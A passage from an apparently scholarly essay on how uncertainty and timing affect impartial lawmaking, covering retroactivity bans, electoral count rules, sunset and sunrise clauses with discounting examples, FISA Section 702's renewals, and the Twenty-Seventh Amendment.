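His argument about lobbying applies only to losers with enough political power to resist. Florida's prisoners could identify themselves, but this did not help them in the legislature. The winners from a retroactive law can identify themselves too, as the Bulls did. Levmore's point therefore supports Krent more than Vermeule allows, because being identifiable helps a coal company and hurts a convict, and American law gives the convict more protection. That point does less to explain why the ban should also protect a rich person from being punished retroactively for a wholly new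 crime.

Vermeule doubts that there is much of a puzzle. Some scholars and judges believe that the ban originally covered civil laws too, and other clauses of the Constitution block some of the worst retroactive civil laws. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) concerned a 1992 law that made a company pay for the health care of retired miners who had worked for it before 1966. Five Supreme Court justices voted to strike the law down as applied to the company. Four called it an uncompensated taking of property, and the fifth, Anthony Kennedy, relied on due process. Vermeule adds that criminal penalties generally do cruder and more stigmatizing harm, so it may make sense to require a veil there and leave legislators better informed and more flexible elsewhere. Legislators might want that flexibility when setting taxes. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in one opinion that Congress must be able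 to adjust tax rates retroactively to bring revenue into line with the budget, but that it may not impose a wholly new tax retroactively.

Dan Kahan (1997), in *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking*, argues that the ban on retroactive criminal legislation keeps this power from the people most likely to misuse it in anger. This explanation has little to do with friends and enemies. Legislators hear mostly about gruesome crimes, and after a notorious one they are tempted to punish too harshly. Judges also see ordinary cases, and Kahan thinks they can be trusted to apply old statutes to new kinds of wrongdoing, as they routinely do. Prospectivity would help with anger too, since a legislature writing a rule in advance has no particular offender before it. But that would not be a veil effect, because an angry legislator may have no stake in the case.

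Legislators can try to get round the ban on retroactive punishment by calling a punishment civil. Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank before a 1996 act made restitution to victims compulsory, and a court later ordered him to pay $7,567.25 under the act. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in January 2026 that this restitution was criminal punishment and so came under the ban. It relied heavily on the act's wording and its place in the criminal code. Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that tests of this kind let legislatures avoid the ban through careful labelling. A legislature might be able to fine people $10,000 for drinking coffee last year, he wrote, if it called the fine civil and let a health agency collect it. He would apply the ban to any penalty that the government imposes for a wrong against the public, whatever its label.

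### Choosing presidents

Rules about who takes power are a good test of prospectivity because the stakes are high and the events are rare. Congress decides by law who follows the vice president in the line of succession. Such a law always concerns future vacancies, but the legislators who pass it may still know whom it will help.

In November 1885 Vice President Thomas Hendricks died, leaving President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, without a deputy. Under the law of the time, the president pro tempore of the Senate was next in line. The Republicans controlled the Senate and gave that post to John Sherman of Ohio, so Cleveland's death would have made a Republican acting president. In January 1886 Congress put the members of the cabinet in line instead. It did so without knowing whether Cleveland would die in office, but everybody knew that Sherman would lose his place in the line. The Republican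 Senate passed the bill anyway, so uncertainty about whom it would affect cannot explain the vote.

Congress changed the order again in 1947, when the vice presidency was once more vacant. Harry Truman, a Democrat, had asked Congress in 1945 to put the Speaker of the House next in line, when the Speaker was also a Democrat. Congress passed the change only after the Republicans had won control, and it put the Republican Speaker, Joseph Martin, first in line. Both laws might have had a strong veil effect if Congress had passed them while the vice president was healthy and the next vacancy seemed decades away.

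After the election of 1876, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about who had won several states, and Congress had to invent a procedure when it already knew which candidate each disputed vote would help. It set up a commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. In a report reproduced by HarpWeek, the committee that drafted the plan wrote that a clear and lawful procedure mattered far more than the advantage of any man or party. Congress still chose the justices by party, according to The Bulwark's *The Crazy, and True, Story of How America Got the Electoral Count*.

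The parties still faced some uncertainty when they agreed to this, because both expected David Davis, an independent justice, to cast the deciding vote. Illinois then elected Davis to the Senate, he declined to serve on the commission, and a Republican justice took his place. The commission awarded every disputed vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, by 8 to 7. Uncertainty about Davis had helped the parties accept a procedure, but it did not make the commissioners impartial.

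Congress argued for another decade about how to count electoral votes. In 1886 Sherman told the Senate that the time was right, since the bill had come up at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887. Schickler, Bimes and Mickey explain in *Safe At Any Speed* (2001) that the act applied the same idea to the states. If a state settled a dispute about its electors under laws it had passed before election day, and did so at least six days before the electors met, Congress had to accept the result. A state legislature could still write rules to suit its party, but it had to do so without knowing how the vote would turn out.

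Sherman was right that nobody in 1886 could know who would run in 1888 or which states would be close. But senators knew who governed the states, so they were much less uncertain about who would certify the next election's result. If a state sent two sets of electors without a final decision under its own laws, the governor's choice would count unless both houses of Congress rejected it. Democrats then governed every state of the former Confederacy, including the three southern states in dispute in 1876, so a senator could guess whom this tie-breaker would favour there.

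The wording also left room for interpretation. In December 2000, when George W. Bush narrowly led Al Gore in Florida, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the act's six-day date as ruling out further recounts in the state. Schickler and colleagues argue from the debates of the 1880s that Congress meant the date as one way for a state to secure its votes, not as a firm deadline. Hawaii missed the date in 1960, and Congress still counted its votes. Legislators had chosen the words without knowing whom they would help, but by 2000 it was clear which candidate would gain from each interpretation.

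Congress rewrote the Electoral Count Act in December 2022. According to EBSCO, President Donald Trump had urged Vice President Mike Pence in 2021 not to certify Joe Biden's victory, and Pence had refused. Under the new law, the vice president has no power to settle disputes over electors. A challenge to a state's votes now needs the support of a fifth of each house, up from one member of each, and states must appoint their electors under laws made before election day.

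Legislators in 2022 could not know who would win in 2024, but they could expect Kamala Harris, a Democrat, to preside over the count, as she did in January 2025 after losing the election. This gave Republicans a reason to limit the vice president's power. Democrats, who had just seen Republicans challenge Biden's votes, had a reason to make challenges harder. Each party could therefore see a particular danger that the bill would reduce, and this probably contributed to their agreement, along with uncertainty about the winner.

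### When the future is easy to predict

A town council that bans living on boats from next January is making a prospective rule, but it knows exactly which families live on boats. Prospectivity does little to hide whom a rule will affect when people will probably go on doing what they do now, especially if stopping would mean losing their home or trade. The imaginary statute against future thieves named Vermeule was an extreme case. Even if a prospective law puts a legislator's friends at some risk, the risk may be too small to make her soften the penalty she wants for her enemies.

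Krent notes that most prospective laws affect things people have already done, such as investing. The effects on investors are especially predictable, because investors cannot undo their investments. For example, a law requiring every coal plant to fit a $2 million filter from next year is prospective, but the owners of existing plants know they will have to pay.

Legislators often respond with a grandfather clause, which exempts existing holders from a new rule. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) lists this among the ways to treat people who acted under the old law, along with compensating them and delaying or phasing in the change. The exemption seems fair to an owner who built her plant when nobody required a filter, but it also means she knows in advance that she will not pay for one. If the cost of the filter keeps out a competitor who would have taken $500,000 of her profits, she gains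 $500,000 from the rule. She would have lobbied against the filter without the exemption, but now she may lobby for an even more expensive one. The grandfather clause reverses her stake in the rule without making her any less certain of it.

The term "grandfather clause" comes from voting laws that several southern states passed after Reconstruction. Oklahoma's 1910 version required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 and his descendants. Hardly any Black Americans could vote on that date. The law was worded generally and applied only to future elections, but its drafters knew which voters it would exempt. The Supreme Court struck the clause down in 1915.

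An exemption that lasts for the life of a power plant gives the plant's owner a bigger stake than one that ends after two years. Transition periods for existing AI models are also temporary exemptions, and their value to a developer depends on how long they last and how soon the developer expects to replace the model.

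## Durability and sunset clauses: how long a rule lasts

How long a rule lasts affects how well its makers can predict what they will get from it. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer who can easily see what a cut in milk subsidies would cost her. It is much harder for her to tell whether she would gain or lose from a lasting ban on political interference with any price, since the ban would also change what she pays for everything she buys.

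The farmer's difficulty comes partly from the ban's generality and partly from its durability, meaning how long people can expect a rule to last and how hard it is to change. Brennan and Buchanan claim that as a rule becomes more general and more permanent, its makers know less about their own stake in it. If the rule will last for ever, they are choosing behind something close to Rawls's veil, even though they know who they are.

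Brennan and Buchanan also expect uncertainty to make people cautious. Suppose a community could pick one member by lot and let him decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everybody would have the same chance of being chosen, but almost everybody would reject the plan, because the harm someone else might do with this power far outweighs the pleasure of having it.

Delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 relied on the durability of the rules they were writing when they appealed to the interests of their descendants. George Mason wanted the people, rather than state legislatures, to elect the House of Representatives. He told the delegates that however rich they were, the course of a few years "not only might but certainly would" scatter their descendants among the lowest classes, so family feeling alone should make them protect the poor. Gouverneur Morris complained about delegates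 who fought for their home states. He argued that none of them could say whether he would still live in the same state the next year, and that they knew even less about where their children would live.

Other writers have applied the idea to decisions that officials make under a constitution. Vermeule takes precedent as the clearest case. If a judge protects a left-wing dissenter's speech today, a later court may have to protect a right-wing dissenter's speech for the same reason, so the judge has to consider whether she can accept the principle as well as the result. The law professor Neal Katyal made a similar argument about impeachment. Republicans deciding in 1998 what counted as an impeachable offence knew that Democrats might later apply the same standard to a Republican president.

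Durability does not make a rule more impartial if the rule is too specific. A pension for one named admiral may run for fifty years, but everyone knows from the start who will collect it. A general rule may also need durability to be impartial. A legislature that must offer a subsidy to every shipbuilder could offer it in the one year when a friend is the only person building ships, and then repeal it.

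### Twenty years at a 10 per cent discount rate

Brennan and Buchanan's argument holds only if rule-makers care about the distant future, and Vermeule doubts that they care enough.

A governing party can choose between two rules, each lasting 20 years. The self-serving rule is worth 10 a year to the party for the first 4 years, while it is sure of staying in power. After that, the rule is equally likely to stay worth 10 a year or to become a loss of 10 a year. The impartial rule is worth 2 a year throughout.

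A party with a discount rate of 10 per cent values 1.1 next year the same as 1 today. An income of *a* a year for *n* years is then worth

*a* × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.1

today. The 4 good years of the self-serving rule are worth 31.7, and the 16 uncertain years add nothing on average. The impartial rule is worth 17.0 over its 20 years, so the party chooses the self-serving one.

| How long the rules last | Discount rate | Self-serving rule | Impartial rule |
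|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 40 years | 0% | 40 | 80 |
| 20 years | 10% | 31.7 | 17.0 |
| For ever | 10% | 31.7 | 20.0 |
| 4 years, then expiry | 10% | 31.7 | 6.3 |

For a party that does not discount, durability works as Brennan and Buchanan say. The two rules tie at 20 years, and every further year adds 2 to the value of the impartial rule and nothing to the other. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, even a permanent impartial rule is worth only 20. Permanence could change the party's choice only if the rate were below about 5.7 per cent.

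Vermeule points out that more uncertainty about the distant future does not help, because it does not lower the discount rate. A party that knows what the next four years hold but can only guess at later years may reasonably ignore the later years. Mason's appeal to posterity has the same weakness. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a benefit that reaches a delegate's grandchildren in fifty years is worth less than a hundredth of the same benefit today. Many delegates from both large and small states pursued their short-term interests, and the Convention had to settle its biggest questions partly by bargaining.

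The argument can still hold if the party is cautious. If the self-serving rule turns against it, the party will lose 53.4 at today's value over the 16 bad years, which is more than the 31.7 it gained first. A party that weighs these losses twice as heavily as gains will value the self-serving rule at only 5.0 and choose the impartial one. The choice flips once it weighs losses about 1.55 times as heavily. So people who dread a disaster as much as Brennan and Buchanan suppose may behave impartially even with a high discount rate.

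A sunset clause undoes this. If both rules expire after 4 years, the self-serving rule is still worth 31.7 and the impartial rule falls to 6.3. Expiry removes exactly the years in which the party did not know how it would fare, and with them the risk that might have made a cautious party hold back. (A delayed start would remove the 4 certain years instead.)

The Sedition Act of 1798 came close to this pattern. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) lists it among the more controversial early temporary laws. The Federalists, who controlled Congress and the presidency, made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, Congress or the president. The act did not cover attacks on the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, their leading opponent. It was to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. Jefferson won the election, but the act had expired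 by the time he took office, so he could not use it against Federalist newspapers. A permanent act would have given the Federalists some reason to worry about how he might enforce it.

### How decision-makers escape a long-lasting rule

Judges who do not want to be bound by a precedent can write it so narrowly that it will never apply again. In *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the Florida recount in December 2000, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the recount denied voters equal protection because officials were judging similar ballots by different standards. Counting methods vary across the United States, so the same reasoning might have upset many later elections, but the Court wrote that its "consideration is limited to the present circumstances". Vermeule observes that this spared the majority from worrying about whom the principle might hurt next. He doubts that the worry would have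 restrained them much, since a justice who wanted Bush to win might gladly have accepted losses in future contests for lesser offices.

Later decision-makers can narrow a rule themselves, a point Vermeule uses against Katyal's argument about impeachment. If Republicans in 1998 expected future Democrats to distinguish the Clinton case anyway, holding back would be "unilateral disarmament". Similarly, in the twenty-year example, if the party expects its opponents to rewrite any rule as soon as they can, in the fifth year, the impartial rule is worth 6.3 to it instead of 17.0, the same as with a four-year sunset clause.

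Rules that a legislature makes for itself are especially easy to escape. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects the claim that legislators write such rules behind a veil of ignorance. She finds the idea attractive but says it does not describe Congress, whose members can change or evade their own procedures whenever they like. Her objection is strongest against budget rules, which nobody outside Congress enforces, and weaker against the ban on ex post facto laws, which judges apply and Congress cannot repeal alone.

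### Why legislators agree to temporary laws

A sunset clause may weaken the veil effect but still help get a law passed. Gersen explains that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if nobody acts. Opponents of a permanent law must get a repeal through both houses and past the president to end it, while supporters of a temporary law must get a renewal through the same process to keep it.

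The First Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison wanted an expiry date because he thought a permanent revenue law offended republican principles, and Congress included one. Temporary laws were already familiar. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures had a standing committee to report on which ones needed renewing.

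An expiry date can win over an opponent by limiting what she might lose. Suppose a legislator thinks a new drug policy has a 40 per cent chance of benefiting her side by 5 units a year and a 60 per cent chance of harming it by 5. Ignoring discounting, she expects to lose 1 a year, or 20 over twenty years, so she votes no. Now suppose the law will expire after 4 years and Congress will renew it only if it has turned out well for her side. She expects to lose 4 during the trial, but then has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 5 a year for 16 years, an expected gain of 32. The law is now worth 28 to her, so she votes yes.

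Her vote depends on who she thinks will control the renewal. If the law's supporters will renew it whatever happens, her expected loss is 20 again. She will accept the sunset clause as long as she thinks the chance of this is below about 58 per cent. Neither she nor the law's supporters know who will have a majority in 4 years, so both sides may be content to leave the decision to whoever wins.

Uncertainty about a future majority helps the two sides agree, but it need not make either of them impartial. The legislator in the example cares only about her own side throughout. A sunset clause also lets both sides wait until a set date and decide again once they know how they have fared.

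Gersen thinks temporary laws let legislators learn how a policy has worked before they decide whether to continue it, and let them experiment without having to repeal a permanent law if the experiment fails. He considers such laws particularly suitable for newly recognized risks, where people know little and may overreact, and uses the response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 as his case study. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to vote again publicly every two years, and the opposition would have a chance to warn voters.

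Renewal may not work as Hamilton hoped. Gersen notes that a temporary law may be easier to pass, and that legislators may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. A ten-year federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent, but in March 2006 Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks.

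### The case against expiry dates

Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws. Her main evidence comes from the tax code, where fewer than two dozen fairly minor provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s. In 2010 a congressional committee listed 251 expiring provisions, 69 of them due to expire that year.

She argues that the constant threat of expiry lets Congress extract more from interest groups. A company is unlikely to pay in advance for twenty years of a tax break that a later Congress might repeal. If the break expires every two years, the company has to return each time to whoever is in office, and they can expect its support. Expiry is also a concern under the veil argument, because members of Congress may be unsure who will use a tax break when they first create it, but by the time they renew it the beneficiaries are lobbying them.

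Expiry dates can also disguise what a law will cost. Congress measures the cost of a tax cut over a fixed number of years, so a cut that expires within that period looks cheaper. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres 2022) describes the tax act of 2017 as an example. Twenty-three of its sections on individual income tax were to expire in December 2025. The act's official cost was about $1.5 trillion over ten years, compared with a projected $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. Critics said at the time that a future Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

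Kysar and Gersen disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Gersen accepts that temporary laws can have a political "dark side" and defends them most firmly in particular fields. Kysar thinks the presumption against them should be weaker in emergencies and for experiments, where the problems she identifies are less likely to arise. They differ more over how well legislators will use the chance to reconsider. Kysar doubts that Congress can tell in advance which laws should expire or after how long, and she expects pressure from interest groups to outweigh whatever it has learned by the expiry date.

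### An experiment on sunset clauses

Research on the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008) suggested that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass. This could be because the clauses win votes, or because legislators attach them to bills that would have passed anyway. Underhill and Ayres ran a randomized experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

In the autumn of 2019, researchers asked 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law and say how strongly they supported it. Each participant saw one law, about either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid. The researchers wrote liberal, conservative and politically neutral versions, and also varied the expiry terms. Some laws had no sunset clause, some expired on a fixed date, and others would expire or continue depending on an evaluation of their results. This made 18 combinations, with an average of about 91 people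 in each.

Sunset clauses raised support for the conservative laws but did not raise support overall. The increase came from liberals, who also became more confident that the sponsors meant well and that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. A sunset clause made conservatives slightly more willing to credit liberal sponsors with good intentions, but no more willing to support a liberal law. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker effect", because one side compromises and the other does not reciprocate.

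They offer several possible explanations as hypotheses for others to test. Liberals may have cared more about the goals of these laws, or may be more willing to judge a policy by its measured results. Republicans held the presidency and the Senate at the time, which may have made Democrats readier to settle for a temporary defeat. Two topics at one political moment are too little evidence to conclude that sunset clauses always favour conservatives.

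The experiment tests whether an expiry date makes people more willing to compromise, not whether they choose more fairly when uncertain about their own stake. The participants had no power over the laws, most probably had little to gain or lose from them, and the researchers did not vary how much anyone knew about who would benefit. To test the veil effect, researchers would have to vary what participants knew about their own prospects while keeping the law the same.

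### Two more years of surveillance

In April 2024 Congress shortened the renewal of a surveillance law with a particular election in mind. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant for each target. This can also capture Americans' messages to them. After a group of House Republicans blocked a five-year renewal, Speaker Mike Johnson cut the term to two years.

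Johnson hoped the shorter term would win over the critics by moving the next debate into a second Trump presidency, if there was one, according to PBS's *House passes reauthorization of key U.S. surveillance program*. KOGO's *House passes modified bill to renew FISA surveillance tool* (2024) quotes Representative Matt Gaetz as saying, "We just bought President Trump an at-bat." He explained that the earlier version would have put off the next renewal until after Trump's presidency. That version's five-year term would have run to April 2029, three months after the end of the next presidential term. The Record reports that legislators also saw the shorter term as a way to make sure the FBI carried out promised reforms.

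Nobody knew in April 2024 who would win in November, but the Republicans whom Johnson needed to win over expected Trump to win. They accepted a shorter law because they thought they would soon be able to get something better. Uncertainty about their prospects did not lead them to accept a fairer law, as it would under a veil effect. The House also voted on whether to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans' communications. That requirement would have applied under a president of either party, and it failed on a 212–212 tie. The Senate passed the two-year renewal by 60 votes to 34.

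Trump won, and the program's critics among his allies got their chance, but it did not go as Gaetz had imagined. When the deadline came in April 2026, Congress extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal, with 22 Republicans against and 42 Democrats in favour (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and the two houses instead agreed to extend the deadline by another 45 days.

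Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was best known for launching mortgage-fraud investigations into people Trump regarded as enemies. Democrats said they would not renew the power while he led the intelligence office, according to CBS News' *Key spy power on verge of lapsing after Trump appoints Bill Pulte* (2026). A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, and the House failed to pass an extension six days later. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. It had never lapsed before, except for a brief technical gap in April 2024 while the Senate finished its work.

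The surveillance continued because a special court had already approved the program until March 2027. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that this approval remained valid after the statute expired. The expiry date, which in 2024 had seemed to set a firm end to the program, therefore left Congress nine more months to argue. In November, Trump's attorney general and intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore and extend the law. By early December it had not done so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

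By then legislators knew the results of the midterm elections. Two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed it. In 2024 the two sides had agreed on an expiry date partly because each could hope to benefit from the next vote. In late 2026 both knew who would be voting in January, and they fought over whether to delay the renewal until then.

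## Delayed effective dates and sunrise clauses

A sunrise clause delays the start of a law until a distant date or a future event. Legislators may know very well who would benefit from the law in the next year or two, but nobody can benefit from it until it takes effect. A sunset clause instead removes the law's later years, whose effects are the hardest to predict.

Vermeule points out that delaying a law's effective date adds no new uncertainty, since a legislator knows just as much about her prospects ten years from now whether the law starts tomorrow or in ten years. But if it starts tomorrow, she can focus on her near and certain gains and ignore the rest. Delay removes those gains and leaves her to decide about years in which she cannot predict her stake. It therefore avoids the discounting of later effects that weakens durability as a device.

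Sunrise clauses delay the effect of particular laws or constitutional provisions. Ranchordas (2016), in *Constitutional Sunrise*, finds them in the constitutions of Belgium, Georgia, India, Ireland and the United States. Some provisions start automatically, while others wait for a condition such as a referendum. Vermeule imagines a constitution under which every ordinary law takes effect a fixed number of years after enactment, though he calls the idea fanciful.

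### Twenty years with a late start

In the twenty-year example, a party with a 10 per cent discount rate preferred a self-serving rule to an impartial one worth 2 a year. The self-serving rule gave the party 10 a year for 4 years, then an equal chance of gaining or losing 10 a year.

Now suppose that neither rule can start until year 4 is over, and that both still end after year 20. The self-serving rule has lost its 4 good years, so it is worth 0 on average. The impartial rule runs for 16 years after a wait of 4, and is worth

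2 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁶) / 0.1 × 1.1⁻⁴ = 10.7.

The party now chooses the impartial rule, and would do so at any discount rate, since an average of 0 stays 0 however heavily the party discounts it. A shorter delay may not be enough:

| Delay before both rules start | Self-serving rule | Impartial rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 17.0 |
| 1 year | 22.6 | 15.2 |
| 2 years | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| 3 years | 6.8 | 12.1 |
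| 4 years | 0 | 10.7 |

With a delay of 2 years, the party still narrowly prefers a rule that favors it. The right delay depends on how far ahead the rule-makers can predict, and a drafter who underestimates this will have postponed the law for little benefit. Delay also makes the impartial rule less valuable to the party, so the party has less reason to pass it.

The example assumes even odds after year 4. If the party thinks it has a probability *q* of ending up on the winning side, the self-serving rule is worth 20*q* − 10 a year to it, which is more than 2 when *q* is above 0.6. A party that confident will choose the self-serving rule no matter how long the delay is.

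Rule-makers act on their own estimate of who will hold power when a rule takes effect, and that estimate can be badly wrong. In 2010 President Mikheil Saakashvili's party, which had a large majority in Georgia's parliament, voted to move much of the president's power to the prime minister after the 2013 presidential election. Saakashvili could not run for a third term, and his opponents suspected that he meant to become prime minister. His party then lost the 2012 parliamentary election, so his rivals got the stronger office. The delay was long enough for power to change hands, but if his party had felt sure of winning when it voted, the delay would not have made it any more impartial.

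### Congressional pay

The clearest American example of a delay rule is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment. Members of Congress set their own pay by law, but under the amendment a change cannot take effect until after the next election of representatives. James Madison introduced the amendment in 1789, and the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992. In *The Sleeper Wakes*, Bernstein calls this history more drawn-out and tortured than that of any other provision of the Constitution.

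Madison said there was "a seeming impropriety" in letting people "put their hand into the public coffers" without any control. But it isn't obvious why the threat of losing an election would not be enough control. Voters can easily notice a pay rise, because Congress has to pass it as a public law and publish its accounts. Vermeule notes that a constitution-maker should worry more about kickbacks and other hidden rewards. He concludes that the amendment must do something that elections do not, and that this depends on the delay.

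A member who expects to lose her seat has the most to gain from an immediate pay rise. On 3 March 1873, its last day, the 42nd Congress raised its members' pay from $5,000 to $7,500 a year and backdated the increase by two years. Members who had lost re-election also collected the money. Madison's unratified amendment would have denied it to them by delaying any change in pay until after the next House election. Newspapers called the law the "Salary Grab", Ohio ratified the amendment in protest, and the next Congress repealed the increase.

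The amendment has much less effect on members who expect to stay. Suppose that Congress passes a raise of $10,000 a year one year before a new Congress meets. Without the amendment, a representative who is certain of re-election would collect an extra $30,000 by the end of her next two-year term. With it, she would collect $20,000, and a representative with an even chance of re-election could expect $10,000 on average. House members who seek re-election usually win more than nine times in ten, so most of them have much better than even odds.

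Even a member in a close race does not face the kind of uncertainty that should make her impartial. She may get $20,000 or nothing, but she cannot lose money from the pay rise, so on financial grounds alone she should still vote for it. She might hold back because, as Vermeule mentions, the money may go to a political rival who takes her seat, or because an unpopular vote would make her less likely to be there to collect it. Delay in this case works mainly by reducing how much she can expect to gain, so that her fear of angry voters matters more.

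The rule fits its purpose loosely in other ways. Madison told the House that a pay rise would have to wait for "a change in the Legislature", so that it could not benefit the people who voted for it. Vermeule observes that preventing that benefit would require a different rule, such as barring those people from the next Congress or paying them at the old rate. Madison's description was also inaccurate about the Senate, because only a third of senators face each election and the rest can vote for a rise knowing that they will still be in office when it starts. Congress would have to wait for three elections to put every senator's seat at risk first, and Vermeule thinks the drafters reasonably accepted a worse fit to avoid the wait.

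A 1989 act set up automatic yearly adjustments to the pay of members of Congress, beginning after the 1990 election. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that this satisfied the Twenty-seventh Amendment, because an election had come between the act and the first adjustment, and the later adjustments were not new laws. Members can therefore receive a rise in the middle of a term without a new vote. They have often voted to block it, which suggests that public anger restrains them more than the amendment does.

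### Offices that legislators create

A legislator could also enrich himself by creating a well-paid office and then taking it. He would need the president's help, and might offer his votes on other matters in return. The Constitution therefore bars members of Congress from appointment to any civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during the term for which voters elected them.

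A permanent bar would fit this aim better. A senator who could never hold the new office would have nothing to gain from it himself, although he might still want it for a friend. An early proposal at the Constitutional Convention would have barred legislators from every federal office until a year after their terms ended. Other delegates feared that this would discourage able and ambitious people from running for Congress. Madison offered a "middle ground" that covered only offices that were new or had been given higher pay, and only for the current term.

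Vermeule thinks the resulting clause makes sense as a delay rule, whatever the delegates intended. Suppose a president promises a representative a new ambassadorship in exchange for his vote. Without the clause, the president could appoint him the next week, but the clause makes him wait until his term ends. If the representative loses the next election, the president no longer needs his vote and can safely break the promise. The president may also lose office, or a new Senate may refuse to confirm the appointment. Given these risks, the representative may well decide that the promise is not worth much.

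The length of the wait depends on how much of the member's term is left, not on how tempting the job is. A senator who has just won a six-year term must wait almost six years, but a representative who votes in the last month of his term waits only a few weeks. By then he knows whether he has won re-election, and often who will be president and which party will control the Senate, so the delay creates little uncertainty.

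Congress has also weakened the bar. President Richard Nixon wanted to make Senator William Saxbe attorney general in 1973, but Saxbe was ineligible because Congress had raised the office's salary during his term. Congress restored the old salary, and the Senate confirmed him. Congress has used this "Saxbe fix" several times since, and lawyers still argue about whether it is constitutional. The fix removes the extra salary that might have tempted a senator to vote for the raise. But it cannot help with a newly created office, because cutting the salary does not undo the senator's vote to create it.

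### The slave trade and other constitutional delays

The Constitution also contains a date that looks like a sunrise clause. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another clause forbade amending the Constitution to make that date earlier. A ban took effect on 1 January 1808, twenty years after ratification.

Vermeule explains why the 1808 clause is not a true delay rule. A delay rule imposes a waiting period on a decision whenever it is made, while the clause blocked a ban on the slave trade only until 1808 and required no delay after that. Congress passed the ban in March 1807, ten months before it could take effect, and knew exactly who would gain and who would lose. If the Constitution had instead required every law on the slave trade to wait twenty years before taking effect, legislators in 1807 would have been voting on the trade of 1827.

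The delegates who wrote the slave trade clause in 1787 also knew whom it would affect. Planters in South Carolina and Georgia wanted to keep importing enslaved people, and the postponement guaranteed them the years they cared about most. When a South Carolinian moved to change the date from 1800 to 1808, Madison objected that twenty years would "produce all the mischief" that anyone could fear from the trade. Delaying a new rule leaves the old one in force for the near years, so if the old rule favours a party, the delay protects that party's most certain gains.

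The Eighteenth Amendment, by contrast, banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from one year after its ratification in January 1919. The delay gave brewers time to close down but left no doubt that they would have to.

The Twenty-Second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms, comes closer to a veil rule. Congress proposed it in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, had won four elections. Republicans disliked Roosevelt, and every Republican who voted on the amendment supported it. But it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, so they could not know who would be the first president it limited, or from which party. The first president it stopped from running again was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, in 1960.

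### Deciding for people who cannot yet vote

*Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet* (Herz-Roiphe and Grewal, 2015) is the first full study of what they call sunrise amendments, constitutional provisions that take effect only after a substantial delay. They identify six instances of sunrise lawmaking in the American Constitution. In their view, several made government more democratic, and at least one shows the harm that such delays can do.

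Proponents see delay as a way to revive constitutional amendment in a country that has almost given it up, because they expect legislators to be less self-interested when a reform cannot affect them soon. But delay weakens democratic accountability. Although any lasting constitutional rule binds people who had no vote on it, when a rule starts at once, its makers also live under it, and voters can punish them if it goes wrong. If it starts in forty years, its makers may be dead, and many of the people living under it will have been born after it passed.

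A sixty-year delay largely removes a legislator's personal stake in a rule instead of hiding it from her. If the rule will start in six years, she may still be in office and cannot tell how she will fare. If it will start in sixty, she can be fairly certain that it won't affect her, much as Robespierre's colleagues knew that they could not sit in the next legislature. She then has no selfish reason to choose badly or to take much care.

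Herz-Roiphe and Grewal would therefore confine sunrise amendments to reforms that increase future generations' capacity to govern themselves. Extending the vote to more people starting in 2060 would qualify because it would give those affected more power to change other rules, but capping public spending starting in 2060 would not, because it would take choices away from them. The 1808 clause shows why the restriction matters, since the people who suffered most from the delay had no vote when the clause was adopted or while it was in force.

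The test is harder to apply to the most disputed reforms. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal discuss using sunrise amendments to reform the Electoral College and the Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population. Both supporters and opponents of changing the Senate could claim to be defending self-government. Someone in California could say that seats in proportion to population would give citizens an equal say, while someone in Wyoming could answer that her state would lose nearly all its influence.

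According to Graber's *Constitutional Reform Transformed* (2022), the constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson once argued that people of all parties should agree on a more democratic constitution and then wait at least ten years before putting it into effect, so that nobody could write it for partisan advantage. The project later became a progressive cause because, Graber explains, the Constitution's least democratic features had come to help Republicans and seemed likely to keep doing so for the foreseeable future.

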